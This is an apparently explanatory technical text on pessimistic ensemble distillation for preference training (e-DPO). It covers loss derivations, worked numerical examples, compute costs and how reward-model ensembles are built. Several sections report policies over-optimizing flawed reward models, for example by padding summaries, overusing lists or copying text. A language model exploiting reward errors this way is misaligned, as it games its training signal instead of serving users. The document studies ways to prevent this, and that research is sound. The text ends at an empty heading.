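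## The training loss for an ensemble of reward models

Theorem 2 leaves $k$ candidate policies to compare by forward KL. Fisch and colleagues train a single policy with a loss that combines distillation and selection. The direct method would take $k$ full training runs, because it distills each reward model into its own policy, then estimates all $k$ divergences and keeps the policy with the lowest.

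### From a constraint to a loss

Let $\pi_i$ again be the policy that is optimal for reward model $r_i$ alone. The problem that Theorem 2 leaves is

$$\min_{\pi}\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi \in \{\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k\}.$$

Gradient descent can't work with a list of allowed policies, so the constraint needs another form. If the training pairs cover every pair of responses, as Theorem 1 assumes, the distillation loss for $r_i$ is zero only when the policy is $\pi_i$. A policy is therefore on the list exactly when the smallest of its $k$ distillation losses is zero. The next step relaxes this requirement by allowing some loss to remain, at a price of $\alpha$ per unit:

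$$\min_{\pi}\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi) + \alpha \min_{i} \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r_i, \pi).$$

Dividing by $\alpha$ and writing $\gamma = \beta/\alpha$ gives the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pdistill}}(\mathcal{S}, \pi) = \min_{r_i \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r_i, \pi) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

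The best policy matches one of the reward models almost exactly when $\gamma$ is small and stays near the reference policy when $\gamma$ is large.

### Why a pessimistic method keeps the smallest loss

Each distillation loss measures how far the policy's reward gaps are from one reward model's gaps, not how low that model scores the policy, so taking the smallest loss is not optimistic. The minimum only expresses the condition that the policy be optimal for at least one plausible reward model. The pessimism comes from the forward KL term, which favors the candidate closest to the reference policy.

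Other ways of combining the losses express other conditions. If $g$ is the policy's gap on a pair, $g_i$ is the gap under reward model $i$, and $\bar g$ is the average of the $g_i$, then

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (g_i - g)^2 = (\bar g - g)^2 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (g_i - \bar g)^2.$$

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, so training on the average loss is the same as distilling the average reward, and the disagreement among the models has no effect. Training on the largest loss would push the policy toward the midpoint between the highest and lowest gaps, which may not match any of the reward models.

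### The training procedure

1. Train $k$ reward models on preference data.
2. Score both responses of every pair with every reward model, once, and store the reward gaps. Store the reference policy's log-probabilities for the same responses.
3. Draw a mini-batch and compute the policy's implicit reward gap for each pair in it.
4. For each reward model, average the squared differences between its gaps and the policy's gaps over the mini-batch.
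5. Keep the smallest of the $k$ averages.
6. Add $\gamma$ times an estimate of the forward KL.
7. Update the policy by a gradient step and return to step 3.

The gradient in step 7 comes only from the KL term and the reward model selected in step 5. A different reward model may be selected on the next mini-batch if its average is the smallest.

The forward KL in step 6 is easy to estimate because it is an average over the reference policy's responses, which don't change during training:

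$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[\log \pi(y \mid x)].$$

The first term is a constant, and the second is the usual supervised training loss on text sampled from the reference policy. *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (2024) uses the same split for diffusion policies. A reverse KL would be less convenient because it averages over the trained policy's responses, which requires fresh samples as the policy changes. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) replaces the reverse KL with a log-likelihood term on a fixed dataset for this reason.

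The KL term needs samples from the reference policy, but the responses in the preference data often come from other models or from people. Fisch and colleagues therefore estimate the term on the reference policy's own outputs, which gave slightly better results in their early experiments. They use the preference data instead only in a theoretical analysis, where they assume that its responses have the same distribution as those outputs.

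### The policy moves to the nearest reward model

Suppose three reward models give a pair of responses gaps of 2.0, 0.5 and −0.5, and the policy's gap is currently 0.4. The squared errors are

$$(2.0-0.4)^2 = 2.56, \qquad (0.5-0.4)^2 = 0.01, \qquad (-0.5-0.4)^2 = 0.81.$$

Step 5 selects the second model's loss, 0.01, so the gradient moves the policy's gap toward 0.5. As the gap approaches 0.5, that loss shrinks further and the other two stay larger, so step 5 still selects it. Without the KL term, the gap stops at 0.5.

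To compare this with the exact worst case, suppose these are the only two possible responses, the reference policy is uniform, and $\beta = 1$.

| Rule | Policy's gap | Probability of first response | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest loss, starting at 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.62 | −0.09 |
| Average loss | 0.67 | 0.66 | −0.13 |
| Largest loss | 0.75 | 0.68 | −0.16 |
| Match the lowest gap | −0.50 | 0.38 | −0.28 |
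| Exact max-min solution | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Matching the lowest gap does worst, although it seems the most pessimistic. A gap of −0.5 favors the second response, which the first reward model scores 2.0 lower than the other. The rule also depends on the order of the responses, because swapping them turns the lowest gap into the highest.

The exact solution is the reference policy, because some weighted average of the three gaps is zero (for example, with a weight of 0.2 on the first model and 0.8 on the third). The training loss contains no such averages because Theorem 2 is stated for a family that isn't convex. The loss has a separate valley around each reward model's gap, and the exact solution lies on the ridge between the valleys at 0.5 and −0.5.

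PEPO, the method in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), takes a minimum over rewards for each response instead of a minimum over losses. If each model's scores in this example average zero, the first response gets 1, 0.25 and −0.25, and the second gets −1, −0.25 and 0.25. The lowest scores are −0.25 and −1, so the combined gap is 0.75 in favor of the first response. This gap is larger than the one nearest-model distillation produces, because the penalty mainly lowers the second response's score.

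### How the starting point and the KL term favor caution

The policy's starting point largely determines which valley it ends up in. Training normally begins at the reference policy, where every implicit reward gap is zero and each reward model's loss is the average of its squared gaps. The model with the smallest gaps therefore has the smallest loss. In the example, the losses at a gap of zero are 4.00, 0.25 and 0.25. The first model would be selected only if the policy's gap passed 1.25, the midpoint between 0.5 and 2.0. The other two models tie, so the outcome depends on how the software breaks ties or on how updates from other pairs shift the policy. If the third gap were −0.8 instead of −0.5, the policy would go from zero to 0.5.

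The starting point thus does some of the work that Theorem 2 assigns to the forward KL. Suppose that the pairs consist of independent samples from the reference policy and that the differences in reward are small compared with $\beta$. Then, with $\mathrm{Var}$ for the variance of the reward over the reference policy's responses, a standard expansion gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(r_i, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(r_i), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi_i) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r_i)}{2\beta^2}.$$

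When the rewards are small, both quantities rank the reward models in the same order, so the model selected at the start is the one whose optimal policy has the lowest forward KL. At $\beta = 0.1$ the rewards are rarely small enough for this, and the two rankings can differ.

Small gaps can reflect justified caution, but they can also come from a reward model that has learned very little. In the extreme case, one member gives every response the same score. Its distillation loss and the KL term are both zero at the reference policy, so the policy never moves. The exact max-min solution has the same weakness, because no policy has a positive advantage under a constant reward.

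The KL term encourages caution more directly. When the policy matches a reward model exactly, only this term remains in the loss. In the two-response example with $\gamma = 0.01$, the total loss is 0.0003 at a gap of 0.5 and 0.0043 at a gap of 2.0, so the global minimum is near the smaller gap. But gradient descent converges to a nearby local minimum, and a $\gamma$ this small can't move a policy out of the one near 2.0. That would take a $\gamma$ above 5. At the minimum near 0.5, a $\gamma$ of 0.01 lowers the final gap by less than 0.001. Halving the gap to 0.25 would take a $\gamma$ of about 8, and no finite value would bring it to zero.

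The term matters more for real text, because the divergence between two distributions over whole responses can be far larger than in a two-response example. *REBEL* (2024), which applies the same squared loss to freshly sampled responses, reports reverse KLs of about 27 to 64 for summarization models after preference training. Forward KL is a different quantity, but if it were 30, a $\gamma$ of 0.01 would add 0.3 to the loss, about the same as the squared loss from a typical error of 0.55 in the reward gap.

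### The minimum depends on the mini-batch

Because the selection happens once per mini-batch, a pair doesn't always move toward its own nearest reward model. Suppose the example also includes a second pair, with gaps of 0.2, 1.5 and 1.0 under the three models and a policy gap of 0.3.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, first pair | 2.56 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Squared error, second pair | 0.01 | 1.44 | 0.49 |
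| Average | 1.29 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Model 3 has the smallest average, although it isn't the nearest model on either pair. The first pair would have moved to 0.5 on its own, but now it moves toward −0.5.

The choice of squared error also affects which reward model is selected. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) argues that reward distillation lacks a good statistical reason for using squared error over alternatives such as absolute error. Both select the same reward model for a single pair, but for these two pairs the average absolute errors are 0.85, 0.65 and 0.80, so the selection would switch to model 2. The results differ because squaring penalizes one large miss more than two moderate ones. Another alternative, which *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) attributes to Yun and colleagues (2025), uses the Bradley-Terry model to convert each reward gap into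 a preference probability, then trains a form of DPO on these soft labels.

Every pair would move toward its nearest reward model if each mini-batch held one pair, while a single model would supply all the targets for each update if the batch held the whole dataset. Fisch and colleagues used 16 pairs per batch and 10,000 steps on 30,000 pairs, so each pair came up about five times, usually with different pairs in the batch. The target for a pair could therefore change during training. They found that the reward model closest to the policy varied across examples. The resulting policy combines parts of several reward models, whereas Theorem 2 would select one of the $k$ candidates for all prompts.

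### One reward model can stand for many

The KL term has a use even when the ensemble has only one member. Write $\Delta r$ for the reward gap $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$. By Proposition 4 of Fisch and colleagues, for any finite $\gamma$ above zero there is some $\lambda \ge 0$ such that a policy that minimizes the training loss also has the lowest forward KL among the optimal policies for all the rewards in a larger family:

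$$\mathcal{S}_\gamma = \bigcup_{r_i \in \mathcal{S}} \Big\{\tilde r : \mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[(\Delta r_i - \Delta \tilde r)^2\big] \le \lambda \Big\}.$$

Each reward model now represents a neighborhood of rewards with similar gaps. The proof sets $\lambda$ to the distillation loss at the minimum of the total training loss. If another policy had a distillation loss of at most $\lambda$ and a lower forward KL, its total loss would be below that minimum, which is a contradiction.

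For example, suppose one reward model has a gap of 2.0, again with two responses, a uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$. With $\gamma = 1$, the minimum is at a policy gap of 1.82. The remaining loss is about 0.03, so the neighborhood contains every gap from 1.82 to 2.18, and the policy matches the smallest and most pessimistic of them. With $\gamma = 4$, the neighborhood widens to about 1.40 to 2.60, and the policy's gap is 1.40.

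A single neighborhood is convex, so the policy solves the worst-case problem over it when the set of possible responses is finite. The union of several neighborhoods is usually not convex. In the three-model example, the neighborhoods around 0.5 and −0.5 don't include a gap of zero unless $\lambda$ reaches 0.25.

The developer sets $\gamma$, not $\lambda$, so the size of the neighborhood is known only after training. Its shape is also rather crude because the limit applies to the average squared error. With 100 equally common pairs and $\lambda = 0.04$, the neighborhood includes a reward that is off by 2 on one pair and exact on the other 99. The limit doesn't distinguish pairs where the reward model had plenty of similar training data from pairs where it had none. An ensemble can distinguish them if its members agree on familiar responses and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

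### Variants and settings

Fisch and colleagues name three versions of the method:

- d-DPO (distilled DPO) uses one reward model and no KL term, so it is plain reward distillation.
- dp-DPO (pessimistic distilled DPO) uses one reward model and the KL term, so its only pessimism comes from the neighborhood in Proposition 4.
- e-DPO (pessimistic ensemble DPO) uses several reward models, five in the experiments, and the KL term.

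A fourth version, p-DPO, adds the KL term to ordinary DPO and uses no reward model.

In the main experiments, $\gamma$ rose linearly from 0.0001 to 0.01 over the 10,000 training steps. This schedule lets the policy first approach a reward model and then pulls it more strongly toward the reference policy. Later runs of e-DPO with a constant $\gamma$ did about as well, so the schedule seems unnecessary. Fisch and colleagues tried seven values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 100 and chose among them using validation data. The learning rate was $10^{-6}$.

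### What the ensemble costs

The extra compute over DPO goes mostly to training the reward models. Fisch and colleagues trained each policy for 10,000 steps on 32 TPU v3 chips (Google's machine-learning processors) and each reward model for 3,000 steps on 16 chips. Both ran at roughly 0.1 steps per second, so a policy took about 890 chip-hours and a reward model about 130. One reward model therefore adds about 15% to the compute for a policy run, and five add about 75%. The five can be trained in parallel. They can also be reused for every value of $\beta$, so in a search over seven values they add about 11%.

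Scoring takes much less chip time. A reward model reads a whole response in one forward pass, while a language model needs a separate pass for each token it writes. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, estimate that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so scoring a response takes about a third as much as training on it. At the speeds above, scoring 30,000 pairs with five models would take about 35 chip-hours and produce only 150,000 reward gaps to store.

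The KL term adds computation because it requires responses sampled from the reference policy. These need to be generated only once, but the policy being trained has to process them during training. With one such response for every preference pair, the policy processes three responses per pair, compared with two in DPO.

Online reinforcement learning keeps generating responses throughout training. The table compares what each method needs while the policy trains. PPO and GRPO are common reinforcement learning algorithms. PPO's critic is an additional model that predicts future reward.

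| Method | Models in use during policy training | New text during policy training | Reward scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Policy, reference | None | None |
| d-DPO | Policy, reference | None | One model, once in advance |
| e-DPO | Policy, reference | None if sampled in advance | $k$ models, once in advance |
| GRPO | Policy, reference, reward model | Every round | Every round |
| PPO | Policy, reference, reward model, critic | Every round | Every round |

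The three offline methods can drop the reference policy from memory if its log-probabilities are already stored. By contrast, using five reward models in PPO instead of one would raise the number of models in memory from four to eight, unless the models shared parts or ran on separate machines.

Online methods spend most of their running time generating responses. In the training runs that *History Rhymes* (2025) measured, generation took 91% of the time for a mathematics model and 84% for a coding model, with responses of up to 16,000 tokens. With limits of 32,000 tokens or more, the share exceeded 95%. Summaries are far shorter, so avoiding generation saves less time. For summarization with models of 2.8 billion parameters, *REBEL* found that DPO used less time and memory than its own online method, which used less than PPO.

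The extra computation also produced better summaries. GPT-4 preferred the online method's summaries to human-written ones 70.2% of the time, compared with 53.7% for DPO. An intermediate version, which sampled fresh responses but reduced the reward model's scores to binary labels for the DPO loss, reached 63.1%. Fresh responses and a reward model together account for a little over half of the improvement, and using score differences instead of binary labels accounts for the rest. Offline distillation keeps the score differences but learns only from responses already in the dataset.

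## How the family of reward models is built

Training against the worst case in a family of reward models protects the policy from an error only if at least one of the models doesn't make it. Suppose a padded, repetitive answer has a true value of 0, but five reward models score it 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 2.2 and 1.8. A concise answer has a true value of 1, and the models score it 0.9, 1.1, 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8. The padded answer's lowest score, 1.8, is still higher than the concise answer's highest, 1.2. A penalty for disagreement doesn't help either, because the standard deviation of the scores is only 0.14 for both answers.

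Now suppose the fifth model scores the padded answer −0.2 instead of 1.8. Whether this corrects the ranking depends on how the scores are combined.

| Combined score | Padded, all five wrong | Padded, fifth model right | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Median | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Average minus half the variance | 1.99 | 1.19 | 0.99 |
| Average minus standard deviation | 1.86 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
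| Lowest | 1.80 | −0.20 | 0.80 |

One correct model is enough for the last two rules, but not for the other three or for e-DPO. The five models' gaps in favor of the padded answer are now 1.2, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and −1.0. The policy starts at a gap of zero, where the two models with gaps of 0.9 have the smallest loss, so on this pair alone it moves toward the padded answer. For e-DPO, some member must be right and also have the gaps closest to the policy's.

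### Subsets with different length biases

If developers suspect a particular error, they can train reward models that make it to different degrees. Fisch and colleagues did this for length. They trained a reward model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, treated it as an oracle that defines the true reward, and used it to relabel all the pairs. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs, where longer means at least 10% more tokens.

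They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs. The longer summary won in a fixed share of each set's pairs, ranging from 20% to 80% across sets. From each set they drew five subsets, in which the longer summary won in 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of pairs, and trained one reward model on each. All five models start from the same language model but should differ in how much they reward length.

This rebalancing discards data. If the longer summary wins in only 6,000 of the 30,000 pairs, a subset in which it wins 80% of the time can have at most 7,500 pairs. Training for 3,000 steps of 64 pairs each would repeat every pair about 26 times. If the longer summary never won, no subset could reverse the bias.

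Fisch and colleagues tracked which reward model was closest to the policy on each training example. When the policy's data favored short summaries, the closest reward model was usually one trained to favor long ones, and vice versa. They suggest that e-DPO benefits from distilling models that don't share the bias of the policy's data.

A simplified calculation shows why the loss would select such models. Suppose each model's gap in favor of the better summary is $1 + a$ if that summary is also the longer one and $1 - a$ if it is the shorter one. Let $a = 2b - 1$ for a model trained on a subset in which the longer summary wins a share $b$ of the time. If the longer summary wins a share $s$ of the time in the policy's data, the model's distillation loss at the start of training is

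$$s(1+a)^2 + (1-s)(1-a)^2.$$

| Longer summary wins in the model's subset | Loss when $s$ = 20% | Loss when $s$ = 50% | Loss when $s$ = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.08 | 1.36 | **0.64** |
| 40% | 1.28 | 1.04 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1.00 | **1.00** | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.80 | 1.04 | 1.28 |
| 80% | **0.64** | 1.36 | 2.08 |

A reward model whose length bias is opposite to that of the policy's data has the smallest loss, because on most pairs its preference about length cancels part of its preference for quality and leaves a small reward gap. This happens whether or not the bias in the data is wrong. When longer summaries win 80% of the time, the model with the smallest loss is the one that most favors short summaries, although the oracle mildly prefers long ones. This may be why e-DPO did best on data that favored short summaries, while distilling a single reward model did best on data that favored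 long ones.

Fisch and colleagues also tried an ensemble of checkpoints, which are copies of one reward model saved at different points in its training, but it brought no gains. Checkpoints share their data and starting weights, so they probably differ mostly in the size of their reward gaps for the same pairs of responses. In that case, e-DPO would mainly distill the checkpoint with the smallest gaps, which amounts to stopping the reward model's training early.

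### Different random seeds

When developers don't have a particular error in mind, they usually repeat the same training with different random seeds. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether it matters if the seeds differ in pretraining or only in fine-tuning. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), using the seed to set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same data, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

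On held-out comparisons, these reward models looked almost the same. At 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Larger differences appeared in best-of-$n$ sampling, where a policy writes $n$ responses and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. These are the average scores of the summaries picked:

| Who scores the summary | $n = 1$ | $n = 64$ | Gain |
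|---|---|---|---|
| The model that picked it | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Models from the same pretraining run | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Models from other pretraining runs | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

About a tenth of the apparent gain disappears when another reward model from the same pretraining run scores the summaries, and about a quarter disappears when the scoring model comes from a different run. Two models from the same run picked the same summary out of 64 in 43% of cases, compared with 26% for models from different runs. Varying only the fine-tuning seed therefore understates how uncertain the rewards are.

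Ensembles of five, each using its members' average score, ranked in the same order. The table gives the share of prompts on which a larger reward model scored the picked response above one from the original policy.

| Task | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

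The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it may share some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used a general language model as a judge. Its judgments confirmed that both kinds of ensemble beat single models, but showed no significant difference between the two kinds on dialogue.

In reinforcement learning, the advantage of ensembles with different pretraining seeds over those with only different fine-tuning seeds depended on model size. On summaries with a weak KL penalty, the policy's final score under the larger reward model was 1.43 when trained with a single 770-million-parameter reward model, 1.56 with an ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds and 2.04 with an ensemble of five pretraining seeds. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the scores were 1.73, 2.36 and 2.37, so the two kinds of ensemble did about equally well.

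It is unclear how much of this carries over to offline distillation. The reward models diverged most on responses that optimization had favored. e-DPO typically uses them to score the preference data instead, and there they are about equally accurate. Equally accurate models can still assign different reward gaps, but models that differ only in seed probably disagree less on these pairs than on new text. Training the models on biased subsets makes them disagree on the pairs themselves.

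### Errors that every member shares

Even with five pretraining seeds, all the reward models had some errors in common. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against these ensembles by reinforcement learning and compared the results with the preference data:

- In dialogue, the share of answers written as lists rose to about half. In the preference data it was about 8%, among both preferred and rejected answers.
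- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text copied from the post.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

The ensembles didn't prevent these changes because all their members gave such responses high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles can measure uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where the two responses are hard to rank, but underestimate it far from the training data. There, all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

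With their smallest reward models, lowering the KL weight from 0.1 to 0.01 on Reddit summaries cut the policy's score under the larger reward model from −0.40 to −1.78 when a single model supplied the reward, and from −0.37 to −0.82 when the reward was averaged over five models pretrained with different seeds. The ensemble thus prevented about two thirds of the decline.

Offline distillation is less prone to this problem because the policy doesn't search for high-scoring responses during training. But the trained policy can still produce responses unlike any in the data, which no member of the ensemble has scored.

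### Adapters, heads and dropout

Five complete reward models are expensive to train and store, so several methods share most of the network among the members.

| Method | What the members share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adapters | The original weights of the language model | A small trainable correction to those weights |
| Several heads | The whole language model | A small network that turns its output into a score |
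| Dropout | All trained weights | Which inputs to the last layer are randomly switched off |

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary adapter ensembles give poor estimates of uncertainty, probably because their members are too similar. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) adds a product of two thin matrices, $BA$, to a frozen weight matrix. Zhai and colleagues stack the $A$ matrices of all the members and train the stack to have a large nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, relative to its overall size:

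$$\frac{\|A\|_*}{\|A\|_F}, \qquad \|A\|_F = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{ij} A_{ij}^2}.$$

For example, if two adapters have $A$ matrices that are single rows of length 1, the ratio is 1 when the rows are identical and 1.41 when they are perpendicular.

Different weights don't guarantee different errors. The preference loss also applies only to the members' average score, so if one member scores the preferred response 3 points above the rejected one and another scores it 1 point below, the loss is the same as if both scored it 1 point above. This is a problem for e-DPO, which distills individual members and needs each one to be a plausible reward model by itself, but not for a method that uses only the average and the spread.

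The extra diversity had mixed effects on accuracy. With reward models based on Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), accuracy on dialogue was 68.5% for a fully fine-tuned model, 71.0% for five ordinary adapters and 72.0% for five diverse ones. With a much smaller model on summaries, the two adapter ensembles tied at 69.7%. The benefit was clearer when Zhai and colleagues trained policies against the ensembles. The ordinary ensemble's uncertainty rose quickly early in training, so it barely separated good responses from those of over-optimized policies. The diverse ensemble's uncertainty rose gradually. A policy trained on the diverse ensemble's average score still over-optimized until Zhai and colleagues added a penalty for uncertainty.

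### Does disagreement predict error?

*RewardUQ* (2026) compared adapters, several heads, dropout and a Bayesian linear head. The Bayesian head replaces a single set of final-layer weights with a probability distribution over them. If $z$ is the language model's numerical representation of a prompt and response, the uncertainty of the score is

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum (z_w - z_l)(z_w - z_l)^\top,$$

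where the sum runs over the training pairs and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior. The uncertainty is large when $z$ points in a direction in which the training pairs rarely differed. Developers could also draw several sets of weights from the distribution to form a family.

Each method gives every response an interval of plausible scores, and *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. Its ranking score increases with confident correct predictions and decreases with confident mistakes:

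$$\frac{CT}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{CF}{F + 0.2T},$$

where $T$ and $F$ are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and $CT$ and $CF$ are the numbers of those that are confident. Suppose a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly and is confident on 40 of these. If it is also confident on 4 of its 20 mistakes, it scores 0.37. If it is confident on 16 of them, which is what shared errors would produce, it scores 0.03.

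No method was consistently best across three training datasets and models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The Bayesian head did best in most settings, but the multi-head ensemble beat it on one dataset. Model size and the starting model mattered most. The Bayesian head and the multi-head ensemble, which don't change the language model, improved considerably when they started from a model already trained to predict preferences. When they started from a general-purpose model, they did worse than adapters and dropout. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

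This advice conflicts somewhat with the results on seeds. Starting every member from the same model, one that already predicts preferences, makes each member more accurate, but all of them inherit that model's errors. *RewardUQ* tested predictions on a fixed benchmark and did not train policies, so it could not show which effect matters more when a policy is optimized against the ensemble.

Coste and colleagues measured disagreement during policy training. When the policy optimized the ensemble's average score, the variance among members nearly tripled, which suggests that the policy had moved toward responses that only some members overrated. With noisy labels, variance grew about 2.5-fold under the average but only 20% when the reward penalized variance. Disagreement is a useful warning of error, but agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because members can share a preference for lists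 and long summaries.

### Rules for combining the scores

Before e-DPO, researchers usually combined an ensemble's scores into a single reward. Coste and colleagues compared their two cautious rules with the plain average. One used the lowest score, and the other subtracted a penalty for disagreement from the average. The penalty was the variance of the members' scores times an adjustable weight.

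Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgment to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on these labels. The members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They optimized a policy with 1.4 billion parameters using either best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses or reinforcement learning with PPO.

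In best-of-$n$ sampling with 44-million-parameter reward models, all three rules (the average, the minimum and the variance penalty) improved the final true score over that of a single model, by about 30% when labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the average still led to overoptimization, while the minimum and the variance penalty did not. In PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score.

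The choice of rule mattered more in PPO than in best-of-$n$ sampling. The table shows how often each ensemble's responses beat those of single reward models when the labels were noisy.

| Reward model size and method | Average | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million, best-of-$n$ | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million, PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion, best-of-$n$ | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion, PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

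Eisenstein and colleagues found less benefit from the cautious rules. In their best-of-64 test on summaries, using 3-billion-parameter reward models pretrained from different seeds, averaging the rewards won 90.0% of comparisons and taking the minimum won 88.3%. With their smallest models, the minimum was slightly ahead, at 72.7% to 72.1%. Together, the two studies suggest that caution helps most when the reward models are small or their labels are noisy. With stronger models, taking the minimum can discard useful information.

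### Putting the scores on a common scale

Rules that use the minimum or the spread need scores without arbitrary constants. Instead of centering the scores afterward, Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty to the preference loss during training:

$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l) + \eta\,(r_w + r_l)^2, \qquad \eta = 0.01.$$

The penalty fixes the additive constant by pulling the two scores toward opposite values. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and warns that researchers often overlook this step. Distillation doesn't need the penalty because it uses only differences between rewards.

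Distillation needs reward models whose reward gaps between responses are similar in size, and models trained for longer on single labels tend to have wider gaps. Suppose a correct reward model favors the better response by 2 on every pair, while a wrong one favors the worse response by 1. At the start of training, their distillation losses are 4 and 1, so e-DPO selects the wrong model only because its gaps are smaller. Mismatched scales also make $\beta$ hard to set, because doubling a reward has the same effect on its optimal policy as halving $\beta$.

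One remedy is to divide each model's gaps by their typical size on a common set of pairs. This removes the accidental differences in scale, but also any justified ones, such as smaller gaps from a less reliable model. Another is to multiply each model's gaps by the constant that makes them best predict held-out labels. If a model's gaps are all the same size, this sets them to 1.39 when the model is right 80% of the time and to 0.41 when it is right 60% of the time.

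Held-out labels are a poor guide when they share the bias that the ensemble is meant to correct. If shorter summaries win 80% of the time, a model that looks only at length and favors long summaries is right 20% of the time. The best constant for that model would be negative, which would make it favor short summaries instead. Matching the typical size of the gaps is therefore safer for deliberately biased subsets.

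### How many members, and which biases

Most of these experiments used five members. Coste and colleagues found a clear improvement from three to four but little from four to five. A rough calculation shows why adding more members of the same kind soon stops helping. Suppose there is a 30% chance that all members share a given error, and that otherwise each has an independent 50% chance of making it. The chance that at least one member avoids the error is then 61% with three members, 68% with five and just under 70% with ten. Raising it above 70% requires a different kind of member, such as one from another pretraining run or one trained on data with a different bias.

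Developers who don't know the bias in advance can start with features that often mislead reward models, such as length, lists and copied text. Covering every combination of three features at five levels each would require 125 reward models. Using two opposite subsets for each feature would require only six, but would miss errors that arise from combinations of features.

Checking the preference data can miss features that a policy will later overuse. Lists, for example, were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, but reinforcement learning made them far more frequent. It is more reliable to train a trial policy, compare its responses with the data, and add reward models that counter whatever has become unusually common. This requires at least one extra training run, and someone still has to judge whether each change is an error or a real improvement.

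Building the family from models pretrained with different seeds is the best-supported choice for biases that nobody has thought of. Few developers can pretrain five models. They could instead start from different public language models, although these experiments did not test that. Training each member on a random split of the data, as PEPO does for its policies, also makes the members differ, but any bias that runs through the whole dataset will appear in every split.

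Validation loss is an unreliable way to choose among the resulting models. In one set of runs by Coste and colleagues, the reward model with the highest validation loss was not overoptimized, while others with lower losses were. If the dataset is biased, dropping the models that fit held-out labels worst could remove the ones that correct the bias.

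## The test of ensemble distillation against DPO

Fisch and colleagues ran their main experiment on the seven length-skewed sets of Reddit summaries, in which the longer summary wins in 20% to 80% of pairs, depending on the set. Every label matches the preference of the oracle, the reward model that stands in for human judgment, and only the selection of pairs is skewed.

The test compared DPO and IPO with the paper's four methods: d-DPO (distilling one reward model), dp-DPO (the same with the forward KL term), e-DPO (five reward models and the KL term) and p-DPO (DPO with the KL term and no reward model). All policies started from PaLM 2 XS, a small Google language model, fine-tuned on human-written summaries. Each trained policy then summarized test posts, and the oracle scored the results. These scores measure the true reward directly, which is impossible when the true reward exists only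 in people's minds.

They tuned $\beta$ on validation data, choosing from seven values, and did the same for $\tau$, its counterpart in IPO. An appendix plots the oracle's scores for these values, so they seem to have used the oracle to choose among them. A developer with skewed data would not have an oracle. The best $\beta$ was larger when the data favored short summaries, so the policy did better by staying closer to the reference policy when the data were more misleading.

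### Why data that favor short summaries are hard

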